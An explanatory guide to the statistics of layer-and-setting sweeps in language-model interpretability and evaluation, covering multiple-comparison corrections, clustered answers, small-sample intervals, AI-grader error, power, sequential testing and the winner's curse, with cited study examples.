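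The study covers 169 groups, such as Asian Hindus or Democrats aged 18 to 29. Each group combines two attributes, and the groups fall into six types according to which attributes they combine, such as age and party. For each pair of groups within a type, Robbani measured how much their answers to Pew Research Center surveys differed, and how much the model's activations differed when it read a description of each group. The score is the correlation between these two sets of differences. Robbani calculated it at 1,089 locations: 1,024 attention heads, 33 points along the main stream of activations and 32 other components. An attention head had the highest score for every type.

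For the maximum test, Robbani shuffled the group labels in the survey data 2,000 times and recalculated the correlation at all 1,024 heads each time. The best head's correlation averaged 0.21 to 0.32 across shuffles, depending on the type. To be in the top 5% of shuffled searches, the best head needed a correlation of about 0.34 to 0.46. With the real labels, the best head exceeded the threshold for its type in all six cases.

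| Attributes | Best head | Held-out correlation | p-value from the maximum test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age and party | 0.74 | 0.59 to 0.63 | < 0.0005 |
| Education and income | 0.68 | 0.58 to 0.63 | < 0.0005 |
| Religion and party | 0.60 | 0.50 to 0.52 | < 0.0005 |
| Race and party | 0.61 | 0.41 to 0.52 | < 0.0005 |
| Race and ideology | 0.50 | 0.30 to 0.41 | 0.0025 |
| Race and religion | 0.45 | 0.21 to 0.32 | 0.0155 |

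The last p-value means that about 30 of the 2,000 shuffled searches found a head at least as good as the real one. (Robbani left out a few groups with missing data for the test, which raised the real maximum for race and religion from 0.45 to 0.49.)

The held-out column shows each correlation when Robbani chose the head on one part of the data and measured it on another. Robbani split the data in two ways. The first used three wordings of the group description to choose the head and a fourth to measure it. The second used half the groups to choose and the rest to measure. The correlations for race and religion fell from 0.45 to between 0.21 and 0.32, a clear case of the winner's curse.

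Even when an effect clearly exists, it can also be uncertain which head is best. In 200 random splits of the groups, head 16 in layer 11 was best 87 times for religion and party, but no head was best more than 22 times for race and religion. For race and religion, the evidence that some head reflects these opinions is much stronger than the evidence for any particular head.

Robbani also reports that head 16 in layer 11 is significant for all six types, even after a Bonferroni correction for 1,024 heads, but the test could not have shown this. The correction requires a p-value below about 0.00005, which takes more than 20,000 shuffles. The test used 1,000, which can't give a p-value below about 0.001. For race and religion, the head's correlation was 0.33. This is below the maximum test's 5% threshold for every type, so it would not be significant after a correction for 1,024 heads. Robbani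 argues that the head needs no such correction because it was the same for all six types, but acknowledges first noticing it in lists of the top ten heads.

The broader finding holds up better. Robbani repeated the search on three versions of a second model, Qwen3-8B, and each time the same five types passed the maximum test while race and religion failed. Groups with similar opinions may also have similar descriptions, which could explain the correlation. After Robbani adjusted for the similarity of the words, the correlation at head 16 was still 0.35 to 0.59 for five types. For race and religion it was 0.23, with p = 0.056.

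Robbani then searched for layers where this information affects the model's answers, by copying activations from a prompt about one group into a prompt about another. For race and ideology, layer 11 had the strongest effect. As the best of 32 layers, it had a p-value of 0.066. But Robbani had singled out layer 11 before this search, on the basis of the earlier correlations, and as a single planned test the same result had a p-value of 0.0020. (Both figures treat the 12 pairs of groups as the observations, not the 240 questions asked about them.)

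### Bonferroni, Holm, step-down tests and false discovery rates

A team with only p-values, for example from a published paper, can't run a maximum test. The simplest alternative is *Bonferroni*, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. For the 100 settings in the example sweep, the threshold is 0.0005. A null setting scores at least 6 out of 50 with probability 0.00048, so a score of 6 just passes.

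Bonferroni is valid however the settings overlap, but overlap makes it stricter than necessary. If the 100 settings were really ten groups of ten identical settings, the best null score would reach 5 out of 50 only about 3% of the time. A score of 5 would therefore pass a maximum test, but Bonferroni would still require 6.

Holm's method gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni and never accepts fewer results. It compares the smallest of m p-values with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first failure. For Robbani's six p-values, Bonferroni would require each to be below 0.05/6, or 0.0083, so the result for race and religion, at 0.0155, would fail. With Holm, the other five pass first, so the threshold for this last one is 0.05 and it passes too. With 100 settings and only a few real effects, Holm makes little difference, because 0.05/99 is almost the same as 0.05/100.

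A *step-down maximum test* combines Holm's approach with shuffling. The team compares its best setting with the shuffled maxima over all 100 settings. If the best setting passes, the team removes it and compares the second best with the maxima over the other 99, and continues until one fails. Brainder's *Why the maximum statistic?* (2017), a post on a brain-imaging statistics blog, explains why this is efficient. A team could justify a claim about one setting by testing every combination of settings that includes it, but 100 settings have 2¹⁰⁰ − 1 combinations. The maximum over a large set is at least as high as the maximum over any part of it, so a score that beats the larger set's maxima also beats the smaller set's, and the team needs at most 100 comparisons.

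The *Benjamini-Hochberg* method controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the accepted results. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the kth p-value is at most 0.05 × k/m, and accepts the first k results. Suppose one setting in the sweep scores 8 out of 50, one scores 6, five score 5 and the rest score less. Bonferroni and Holm accept only the settings that scored 8 and 6. Benjamini-Hochberg also accepts the five that scored 5, because the p-value for that score is 0.0032 and the threshold for the seventh result is 0.0035. The method's standard guarantee covers independent tests and some common kinds of overlap between tests, but not every kind.

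The 5% applies to the accepted results as a group, so a team can't pick one of them and claim a 5% error rate for it. Adding easy tests also relaxes the threshold for the others. Suppose the team adds 60 tests that are certain to succeed, such as whether the model can do simple sums. With 160 tests in the set, the threshold for the 61st smallest p-value is 0.019. A single score of 4 out of 50 in the sweep, with a p-value of 0.018, would then be accepted, even though most null sweeps contain such a score.

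| Method | Error it limits to 5% | Claim it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum test | Any false positive | The capability appears at some setting |
| Bonferroni | Any false positive | The same, when only p-values are available |
| Holm or step-down maximum | Any false positive | The capability appears at these particular settings |
| Benjamini-Hochberg | Expected share of false positives | The effect appears across roughly this range of layers |

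Benjamini-Hochberg suits maps of where an effect appears, because a few false positives don't change the overall picture. Leckie, Todd and Foster (2026) used it in *Signatures of Semantic Search in the Activations of Large Language Models*, where they asked models to list animals. They tested at each layer whether the next animal was less active just before the model switched category, for example from farm animals to sea animals. In most of the models, the effect appeared from the early-middle layers onwards, and an error at one layer would barely change that conclusion.

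These methods work only if they are applied to the right set of tests. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) compared pairs of layers by how well they predict activity in 416 brain regions, and applied Benjamini-Hochberg separately to each pair. This works for a claim about a pair chosen in advance, but a claim about whichever pair differed in the most regions would also need a correction for the number of pairs.

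### When the effect is real but the claim doesn't follow

One of the four heads in *The Anxiety of Influence* passed a Bonferroni correction over all 144 heads, so its result wasn't luck. But further checks showed that it attends strongly to everything earlier in the text, not just to repeated words, and the researchers had to withdraw their interpretation.

Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, reports a more general problem of this kind. After a probe finds a property in a layer, researchers often delete the direction it used and check whether the model gets worse at its task. If w is that direction, scaled to length one, the deletion replaces the activations h with

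h′ = h − (h · w)w.

A large drop in accuracy is supposed to show that the model needs the property. Jiang tested this on tasks such as tracking whether a string of 0s and 1s has contained an odd number of 1s so far, and counting how many brackets are still open.

The first difficulty was choosing the layer. On the bracket task, probes were 100% accurate at two to four consecutive layers, so which one counted as best depended on the random seed. In one small model, the choice was between a layer where deletion reduced the model's above-chance accuracy by 12% to 14% and another where it didn't reduce it at all. Jiang settled ties by taking the earliest layer within half a percentage point of the best. Ties are also common when scores are whole numbers, so a team should write down a rule for them before it runs a sweep.

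To test for luck, Jiang compared the probe's direction with 500 random ones, using the same formula with an added 1, so the smallest possible p-value was about 0.002. Jiang applied Holm's method to the eight main tests, and every corrected p-value was 0.02 or less. With only 100 random directions, none of the eight could have passed, because Holm's method requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.00625 and it could not have been lower than about 0.01.

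The probe's direction clearly mattered more than a random one, but the deletion did not remove the information about the property. When Jiang trained a new probe on the activations after the deletion, it predicted the property as accurately as before. Accuracy was 100% both times in one model and went from 98.7% to 98.8% in another.

In Jiang's example, the activations store a value y twice, as (y, y), and the probe reads the first copy. Deleting the probe's direction leaves (0, y). If the model also reads the first copy, its accuracy collapses although y is still available. If it reads only the second copy, its accuracy doesn't change, even if the model can't do the task without y. Neither result shows whether the model needs the property.

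Jiang therefore kept deleting directions until a new probe did no better than chance or the number of deletions reached a limit. In two larger pretrained models, deleting a single direction had little or no clear effect on the odd-or-even task. Deleting up to 256 removed an average of 71% of above-chance accuracy in one model and 89% in the other, with wide variation between seeds, while deleting the same number of random directions removed less than 3%. A researcher who stopped after deleting one direction could have wrongly concluded that these models don't use the property.

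## Counting observations and deciding how many are needed

A team can correct for all 100 settings and still be far too confident if it miscounts its observations. Suppose it samples 20 answers for each of the 50 concepts to get a more precise score at one setting. It now has 1,000 answers, but still only 50 concepts. If the model recognises "bread" easily, most of the 20 answers for that concept will be right, and if it can't recognise "justice", most of those 20 will be wrong.

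In an extreme case, the model lacks the capability and each vector pushes it towards one arbitrary word from the list, which it gives all 20 times. If 3 of the 50 words happen to be right, the score is 60 out of 1,000. With 1,000 independent guesses at 2% each, the probability of scoring at least 60 is less than one in a billion. But there were only 50 independent guesses, and the probability of getting at least 3 right is 7.8%, which isn't significant.

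### The design effect

Statisticians measure the cost of repetition with the *design effect*. For m answers per concept, it is

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where ρ is the correlation between answers about the same concept. If ρ is 0, these answers are no more alike than answers about different concepts. If ρ is 1, the model gets each concept right every time or never. Dividing the number of answers by the design effect gives the number of independent answers that would be equally informative. With m = 20 and ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 6.7, so 1,000 answers carry the information of about 149. The margin of error is √6.7, or about 2.6, times as wide as it would be for 1,000 independent answers.

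| Answers per concept | Total answers for 50 concepts | Equivalent independent answers (ρ = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 5 | 250 | 114 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 149 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 167 |

The team would learn as much by testing 149 different concepts once each.

Correlations in real evaluations are often higher than 0.3. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems and found correlations of 0.59 to 0.95. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. Even unlimited repetition would have narrowed the typical model's margin of error by only 14%. The models sampled their answers with little randomness, and more randomness would probably lower the correlations.

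Repetition is more useful when a model often gives different answers to the same question. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) works through a comparison of two models on 198 questions, with a correlation of one-third. Collecting ten answers per question instead of one reduces the smallest difference the comparison can reliably detect from 13.2 percentage points to 7.5. A pilot with two or three answers per concept gives a rough estimate of ρ, which is enough to decide whether more repetition is worthwhile.

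### Resampling the right unit

To get a margin of error that applies to new concepts, the team can resample whole concepts, a method called the *cluster bootstrap*:

1. Draw 50 concepts at random from the 50 tested, allowing repeats.
2. Take all 20 answers for each concept drawn, and calculate the score.
3. Repeat this several thousand times, and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores.

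For a p-value, the team shuffles whole concepts instead.

The right unit depends on what the team wants to generalise to.

| The claim covers | What to resample | What narrows the margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| New answers about the same concepts | Answers, separately for each concept | More answers |
| New concepts | Whole concepts | More concepts |
| New wordings of the question | Whole prompts | More prompts |
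| New training runs | Whole training seeds | More trained models |

Retraining with a different seed produces a new model, but changing the sampling seed only changes the words sampled from the same model. Results from a hundred sampling seeds therefore don't show whether a retrained model would have the capability.

Pooling all the answers gives the wrong margin for both of the first two claims. In the programming experiment, Zhou and colleagues found that the pooled margin was typically half the correct width for new problems and twice the correct width for the same 99 problems.

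The example sweep has only two prompts, so it can't support a claim about wordings in general. Even if concept vectors beat random vectors with both prompts, sign flipping gives only 2² = 4 arrangements, so p can't be below 0.25. The team would need at least five prompts, with concept vectors ahead on all of them, to get p as low as 1/32, or about 0.03.

Adding more concepts is not always more useful than adding more prompts. On the multiple-choice exam MMLU, *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) attributes about 80% of the variance in the score to the choice of questions and 2.7% to the prompts. But in concept injection, a rigid answer format was enough to suppress detection in one model, so prompts may matter more there.

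Resampling whole units also fails when there are too few of them. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested a model on school maths problems made by varying the details of a set of templates. Scores on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points when the problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they came from 10. Ordinary 95% intervals for the 10-template tests contained the true score 51% of the time, and resampling whole templates raised this to only 85%. On a programming benchmark with all the tasks from one repository, resampling repositories gave intervals that never contained the true score, because every resample contained the same repository. Qiu instead estimated the correlation from separate earlier data and widened the ordinary intervals by the square root of the design effect. For scores based on single attempts, the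 widened intervals contained the true score close to 95% of the time.

Interpretability papers sometimes count the wrong unit as an observation. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) reports narrower error bars for months than for weekdays and attributes this to having 1,584 results for months and only 294 for weekdays. But the 1,584 results come from combinations of just 12 months, so they overlap heavily. In the animal-listing study, Leckie and colleagues treated each list as one observation in most tests. But when they compared steering with random noise, they pooled every switch between categories from all the lists, even though choices within a list depend on each other. Steering raised one model's switching rate from 29% to 70%, so the effect is probably real, but the p-value is likely too small.

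### Small samples and zero counts

Most researchers calculate the margin of error for a score p from n trials with the normal approximation:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

This formula assumes that the error follows a symmetrical bell curve, and it estimates the curve's width from the observed score. Both the assumption and the estimate work poorly when successes are rare and the sample is small. If a model fails all 50 attempts, the formula gives a margin of zero, which wrongly implies that the model can never succeed.

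The *Wilson interval* instead contains every true rate r that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the score, using the standard error that r itself implies:

|p − r| ≤ 1.96 × √(r(1 − r)/n).

The *exact interval* (also called Clopper-Pearson) uses binomial probabilities and contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is.

| Score | Normal approximation | Wilson | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
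| 0 out of 50 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 7.1% | 0% to 7.1% |
| 1 out of 50 | −1.9% to 5.9% | 0.4% to 10.5% | 0.1% to 10.6% |
| 4 out of 50 | 0.5% to 15.5% | 3.2% to 18.8% | 2.2% to 19.2% |

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests of 3 to 100 questions. Even with 100 questions, 95% intervals from the normal approximation contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and coverage was worse with fewer questions. They recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals over exact ones, which are usually wider than necessary. Miller recommends the normal approximation for evaluations with many questions, and Bowyer and colleagues agree that it works for those.

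The intervals in the table don't account for repeated answers. A rough correction is to set n to the equivalent number of independent answers. If the model gets 100 of the 1,000 answers right, the Wilson interval is 8.3% to 12.0% with n = 1,000, but 6.1% to 15.9% with the equivalent n of 149.

Zero counts are common in control trials. Suppose the model never reports an injected thought in 100 trials without an injection. If its true false-positive rate is r, the probability of seeing no false positives in 100 trials is (1 − r)¹⁰⁰. This equals 5% when r is 2.95%, so the team can say with 95% confidence (one-sided) only that the rate is below about 3%. For n trials with no false positives, this upper bound is approximately 3/n. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1%, the team would need 299 trials with no false positives.

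Repetition weakens this bound too. If the 100 trials were 10 wordings asked 10 times each, and the model always gave the same answer to the same wording, the team would have only 10 independent trials, and the true rate could be as high as 26%.

### Errors by an AI grader

Mistakes by an AI grader can look like a capability. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, describe a grader by two numbers. *Sensitivity* is the share of right answers that it accepts, and *specificity* is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. If the true success rate is θ, the expected score is

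score = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity).

A grader that accepts 2% of wrong answers gives every setting an expected score of at least 2%, even if the model never names a concept. In the example sweep, a model without the capability also guesses correctly 2% of the time. The grader wrongly accepts 2% of the other 98%, so the expected score is almost 4%. If the settings are independent, the chance that the best of 100 settings scores at least 6 out of 50 rises from 4.7% to about 75%.

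Shuffling the pairs of answers and concepts can correct the threshold because the grader also accepts some mismatched pairs. But this works only if the grading is *blind*, so that the grader doesn't know which concept the team injected or which setting the answer came from. The team can mix real and shuffled pairs in random order and ask the grader, for every pair, whether the answer names the concept.

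Blinding should also cover the people who check the grader. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) describes an AI judge that was not shown which model had produced each answer. The judge came from the same company as one of the four models but was no more lenient towards that model. But the form for human checkers displayed the judge's verdict, which the paper acknowledges could have biased their answers towards it.

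In the example sweep, the grader would accept only about 200 of the 5,000 answers if the model lacked the capability. A person could check all of these, mixed with a random sample of the rejected answers, in an afternoon. Asking the AI grader again is a poor substitute because AI judges tend to repeat their mistakes. In Zhang and Martinez (2025), *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, seven AI judges each rated answers ten times. On a test set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, a judge's ten ratings were equivalent to only 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones.

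If there are too many accepted answers to check, human labels on a sample can still correct the score. Rearranging the formula above gives

θ = (score + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

If the score is 10% and the grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98%, the corrected rate is 0.08/0.88, or 9.1%. The margin of error must also allow for uncertainty about the grader. If people check 100 wrong answers and find that the grader accepted 2, its false acceptance rate could be anywhere from 0.5% to 7.0%, so grader errors alone could explain a score of 6%. When most answers are wrong, the team should use most of its human checks on wrong answers, because the false acceptance rate determines how high a score grader errors alone could produce.

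The correction becomes unstable when there are few labels or the grader is inaccurate. In the recommender study, one estimate of specificity was based on three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

The grader may also make different mistakes with different models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two models on biology questions and found that one grader's sensitivity + specificity − 1 was 0.38 for one model's answers but only 0.09 for the other's. Using a single correction for both models led to a confident conclusion that the better model was worse. Something similar could happen within a sweep, because strong injections often produce garbled answers that are harder to grade. The team should check the grader separately at each strength.

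### How large an effect the sweep can detect

The *power* of a test is the probability that it detects an effect of a given size. In the example sweep, a setting passes if it scores at least 6 out of 50.

| True success rate at a setting | Chance that the setting passes |
|---|---|
| 5% | 4% |
| 10% | 38% |
| 15% | 78% |
| 20% | 95% |

The sweep would almost certainly detect a true rate of 20%, but would usually miss one of 10%, even though that is five times the chance rate. If several settings have the capability, at least one is more likely to pass.

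The team could use fewer trials by running a coarse pilot first. It might test 20 settings spread across the full range on 50 concepts each, then test only the best one on 400 new concepts. This takes 1,400 trials instead of 5,000. Since the final test covers one setting on new data, it needs no correction for the search. A score of 14 out of 400 is significant, and a setting with a true rate of 5% would reach it more than 90% of the time.

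| Plan | Trials | Chance of detecting one setting with a true rate of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 settings, 50 concepts each | 5,000 | 38% |
| 20 settings, 50 concepts each, then the best one on 400 new concepts | 1,400 | 77%, if the pilot includes that setting |

Most of the remaining risk in the second plan is that a setting with no real effect scores highest in the pilot by chance. Taking the best three settings forward would reduce this risk but would require a correction for three tests. The more serious weakness is that the pilot's coarse grid skips 80 settings, so it may completely miss a capability that appears only at, say, layer 20 and strength 4. The plan makes sense when neighbouring layers and strengths give similar results, which the team can check on an easier task first.

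Comparing two models takes more data, because the difference between them is usually smaller than either score. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of δ at the 5% level, Miller gives the required number of questions as

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × v / δ²,

where v is the variance of the difference between the two models' scores on the same question. With v = 1/9 and a difference of 3 percentage points, n is 969. Halving the difference would quadruple the number of questions.

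### What a negative sweep can rule out

If no setting reaches 6 out of 50, the team can rule out high success rates but can't conclude that the model lacks the capability. A setting with a true rate of 20% would pass 95% of the time, so the team can be 95% confident that none of the 100 settings has a rate that high, though a rate of 10% remains quite possible. The team doesn't need to correct for the number of settings, because it would miss a setting with a 20% rate only if that setting scored below 6, whatever the others scored.

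This conclusion covers only the settings, prompts and kinds of concept that the team tested. It also depends on the grader recognising right answers. If the grader accepts only half of them, a true rate of 40% looks like 20%, and the team can rule out only true rates of 40% or more.

A *positive control* helps show that the experiment could have found something. For example, the team can train a copy of the model to name injected concepts and run the same sweep on it. If that sweep also finds nothing, the injection, the prompts or the grading is probably faulty.

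A negative result should come with the smallest effect the experiment could reliably detect. Zhou and colleagues compared two prompts and noted that, with 99 problems, they had less than an 80% chance of detecting differences below about 5 percentage points, so they did not claim that the wording has no effect.

### Monitoring a sweep as it grows

Researchers often look at early results and then decide whether to collect more. An ordinary p-value doesn't account for this. If a team keeps adding concepts and retesting until p falls below 0.05, even a model without the capability will eventually pass. The simplest solution is to fix the number of looks in advance and divide the 0.05 threshold between them, for example by requiring p below 0.025 at each of two looks, after 50 concepts and after 100.

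*E-values* let the team look as often as it likes. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, explains an e-value as a gambler's winnings from betting against the null in a game that is fair if the null is true. Suppose the team starts with $1 at each setting and bets on a success rate of 10% against the null rate of 2%. Each right answer multiplies the money by 10%/2%, or 5, and each wrong answer multiplies it by 90%/98%, or about 0.92. If the null is true, the average multiplier is

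0.02 × 5 + 0.98 × 0.918 = 1,

so the team can't expect to gain anything. The probability that the money ever reaches $20 is then at most 1 in 20, however long the team plays. For one setting, the team can therefore stop and declare a positive result as soon as it has $20. *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) points out that a test like this is equivalent to Wald's much older sequential probability ratio test, without its rule for accepting the null.

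With 100 settings, a Bonferroni correction raises the target to $2,000 for each. A setting just reaches it with 7 right answers out of 50, compared with 6 if the team fixes the number of trials in advance. In exchange, the team can stop or continue at any point, and abandon hopeless settings early, without increasing the risk of a false positive. A setting with a true rate of 20% would typically reach $2,000 after about 30 trials, and one with a rate of 10% after about 100.

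If the team might add settings later, it has to reserve part of the 5% for them before it starts. It could allow 4% for the first 100 settings and keep 1% for any others, which would raise the target for each of the first 100 to $2,500.

The team also needs to know how precise the score is while the sweep is running. An ordinary 95% interval is valid only if the number of trials was fixed beforehand. Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, instead construct a *confidence sequence*, a series of intervals with at least a 95% chance that they all contain the true score. The team can stop as soon as the current interval is narrow enough.

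Repeated answers cause the same problem for e-values as for other tests. If the model gives the same right answer 20 times, a team that bets on each answer multiplies its money by 5 twenty times for a single success. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026), which tests whether models understand financial charts, avoids this by betting on the combined score for each independent episode instead of on the related questions within it. In a concept-injection sweep, the team should place one bet per concept.

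## Estimating the size of an effect after choosing the best setting

A sweep can pass the maximum test and still give a badly inflated success rate. Suppose the model in the example sweep names injected concepts at a true rate of 10% at every setting. The best of 100 independent settings will score 22% or more in about 61% of sweeps. In those sweeps, the team would correctly conclude that the model has the capability but would report more than twice the true rate.

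### What determines the bias

The bias grows with the number of settings and with the noise in each score. The table shows the average best score when every setting has a true rate of 10%.

| Independent settings | 50 concepts each | 200 concepts each |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16.9% | 13.4% |
| 100 | 21.9% | 15.7% |
| 1,000 | 25.9% | 17.5% |

Correlation between settings reduces the bias. If all settings have the same true rate, then roughly

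bias = σ × √(1 − ρ) × c,

where σ is the standard error of one score, ρ is the correlation between the errors at two settings, and c is the average maximum of that many independent draws from a standard normal distribution (1.54 for 10 draws, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000). With 50 concepts, σ is 4.2 percentage points. For 100 settings, the formula gives a bias of 10.6 points if ρ is 0 and 5.3 points if ρ is 0.75. The first figure is slightly below the table's 11.9 because low success rates have a longer upper tail than the normal distribution.

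ρ is easy to get wrong because it depends on which score is used, so a team should estimate it for the score it uses to rank settings. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) studied developers who test several versions of a model privately and publish the best. In one family of sibling models, right and wrong answers had a correlation of 0.90 across all questions, but overall leaderboard scores had a correlation of only 0.46. The leaderboard score weights several benchmarks equally, and most of the noise in it came from a small maths benchmark on which the siblings differed more. Under the correlations Yang and Chen considered, testing 27 versions inflates the best score about as much as testing 5 to 19 independent ones.

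If one setting is much better than the rest, it will win with or without luck, and the bias nearly vanishes. In simulations by Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026, *Inference conditional on selection*), ordinary 90% confidence intervals for a winner contained its true value less than 1% of the time when there was no real effect, 78% of the time with a medium effect and 89% with a strong one.

Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) explain in *Valuing Winners* that a winning score can overstate two true values, the chosen setting's rate and the best setting's rate. Suppose the winning setting scores 22% but has a true rate of 12%, while the best setting has a true rate of 15%. The score is 10 points too high for the chosen setting and 7 points too high for the best one. The team loses 3 points by choosing the wrong setting. Measuring the chosen setting again corrects the 10-point error, but it can't show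 that a better setting exists.

### Choosing on one half and measuring on the other

The simplest remedy is to split the concepts:

1. Before looking at any results, divide the 50 concepts at random into two halves, and use the same halves at every setting.
2. Choose the setting using only the first half. This includes choosing the prompt and the grading rule.
3. Write down the choice.
4. Score that one setting on the second half, and report this score with an ordinary confidence interval.

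Luck in the first half of the data can't raise the score on the second half, so the method works even if the team chose the setting informally, by browsing outputs. A conditional interval, described below, requires an exact selection rule.

Splitting the concepts makes the estimate less precise. If the true rate is 10%, the standard error is 6 percentage points with 25 concepts, compared with 4.2 with all 50. The team is also more likely to choose a poor setting. Model researchers can often avoid both problems by testing the chosen setting on new concepts, as in the previous section's two-stage plan. Using 200 new concepts adds only 200 trials to the original 5,000 and reduces the standard error to 2.1 points.

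### Repeating and nesting the split

When new data are scarce, the team can swap the halves, repeat the procedure and average the two held-out scores. This is called *cross-fitting*. If the best setting differs between the halves, the average measures how well the selection procedure works, not how well either setting does.

In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) chose a layer and strength using two random seeds, scored that setting on a third, and rotated the seeds. The three rounds are not independent experiments, because the same concepts help to choose the setting in one round and measure it in another. The researchers warn readers not to treat the spread of the three scores as if the rounds were independent.

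A probe needs training as well as a choice of layer, so researchers often use *nested cross-validation*. Suppose a team wants to choose among 32 layers:

1. Divide the texts into five parts and set one aside.
2. Within the other four parts, train probes on three and test them on the fourth, rotating until each part has been the test. Choose the layer with the best average.
3. Train a new probe at that layer on all four parts, and test it on the part set aside.
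4. Repeat with each of the five parts set aside in turn, and average the five scores.

Nested cross-validation takes 5 × 4 × 32 = 640 probes to make the choices and 5 more for the final tests, compared with 160 for ordinary five-part cross-validation. *Nested cross-validation when selecting classifiers is overzealous for most practical applications*, a 2018 paper, argues that the extra computation is usually unnecessary for picking a good model. The nested method can still be useful here because the team publishes a score, and a bias that affects every layer about equally will inflate that score even though it won't change which layer scores highest.

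*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports using nested cross-validation to show that its probe scores were not inflated. The nested score was 0.905 for one model and 0.788 for another, compared with 0.910 and 0.761 from ordinary cross-validation. But the ordinary version used a fixed number of dimensions instead of picking the best one, so the comparison gives little information about how much picking the best would have inflated the scores. The nested version also searched only over the number of dimensions, so it did not test for inflation from choosing the layer.

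A simpler method, for a team with separate test data, is to choose the setting without using that data and then measure the effect on it. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) chose among 32 layers by cross-validation within the training data, then evaluated the probes on other datasets.

### Correcting a score without new data

Sometimes the team can't collect more data, or a reader has only the published scores. One option is *shrinkage*, which moves each score towards the average of all the settings:

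corrected score = average + α × (score − average),

α = variance of the true rates / (variance of the true rates + variance from luck).

Suppose the 100 scores average 10% and have a variance of 27 squared percentage points. With 50 concepts and a rate near 10%, luck alone gives a variance of about 18, which leaves 9 for real differences between settings. So α is 9/27, or one-third, and a best score of 22% shrinks to 14%. If the scores varied no more than expected from luck, α would be zero and the estimate would be 10%.

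Shrinkage works badly when a capability appears at only one setting. If 99 settings had a true rate of 2% and one had a true rate of 50%, the same calculation would turn a score of 50% into about 42%. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues, 2025) proposes a version for online experiments that adjusts the amount of shrinkage for each experiment, to make the result depend less on the assumed spread of true effects.

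Another option is a *conditional interval*, which accounts for the team reporting this setting only because it beat the runner-up. For each possible true rate, the team calculates how unusual the winning score would be among only those sweeps where it exceeds the runner-up's score. Suppose the winner scores 22% with a standard error of 4.2 points. If the runner-up scored 8%, the 95% interval is about 14% to 30%, almost the same as an ordinary one. If the runner-up scored 20%, the interval runs from zero to about 30%, because even a poor setting could have won narrowly by luck. When neighbouring layers in a sweep have similar scores, the interval will often be too wide to be useful.

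A Bonferroni interval is easier to calculate than a conditional interval. For 100 settings, a 95% Bonferroni interval extends about 3.5 standard errors each way instead of 1.96. It has the right coverage on average over all sweeps, but Neufeld and colleagues show that its coverage can be too low when the wrong candidate wins. In their simulation with one better candidate, 90% Bonferroni intervals contained the winner's true value 98% of the time overall, but only 81% of the time when another candidate won. They prefer conditional intervals for this reason.

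Newer methods are designed to avoid very wide intervals. A hybrid method limits the width of the conditional interval by using a simultaneous interval, which is valid for all the settings at once. Berman and colleagues found the hybrid method overly cautious in their simulations. Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (2026) add some randomness to the choice of winner in *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity*. This makes the intervals shorter than those of existing methods, and the choice is still nearly as good.

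No single correction method is best in every case. When Berman and colleagues compared methods on simulated experiments with two treatments, cross-fitting had the least bias when the treatments were similar, and the uncorrected score did best when they were very different. A team running a sweep usually doesn't know which case applies, so testing the winning setting on new data is the safest choice.

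### Which data to hold out

New answers about the same concepts can't support a general claim, as the previous section explained, and they don't remove the winner's curse either. Suppose the model always gives the same answers at a given setting, and one setting wins because it happens to suit 11 of the 50 concepts. The success rate will be 22% again on new answers about those 50, but it will drop back to about 10% on new concepts.

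This is a realistic concern because concepts differ widely. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, a simple regression on the concept vectors accounted for 44% of the variance in detection rates across 500 concepts. *Topological Steering* (2026) reports that its winning configuration beat the baseline with all five random seeds, but every run used the same data split, so the result shows only that the gain doesn't depend on a lucky seed.

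The team should therefore hold out examples of whatever its claim covers. Robbani held out prompts in one analysis and demographic groups in another. If the claim covers both new concepts and new prompts, some test trials must pair a new concept with a new prompt.

To support a claim about models in general, a team needs held-out models. It can choose a rule using some models, such as "inject two-thirds of the way through the network", and apply it unchanged to others. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) steered exactly two layers in every model. In one model, this left out the layer with the largest direct effect on the output, which a team searching for the best result would probably have kept.

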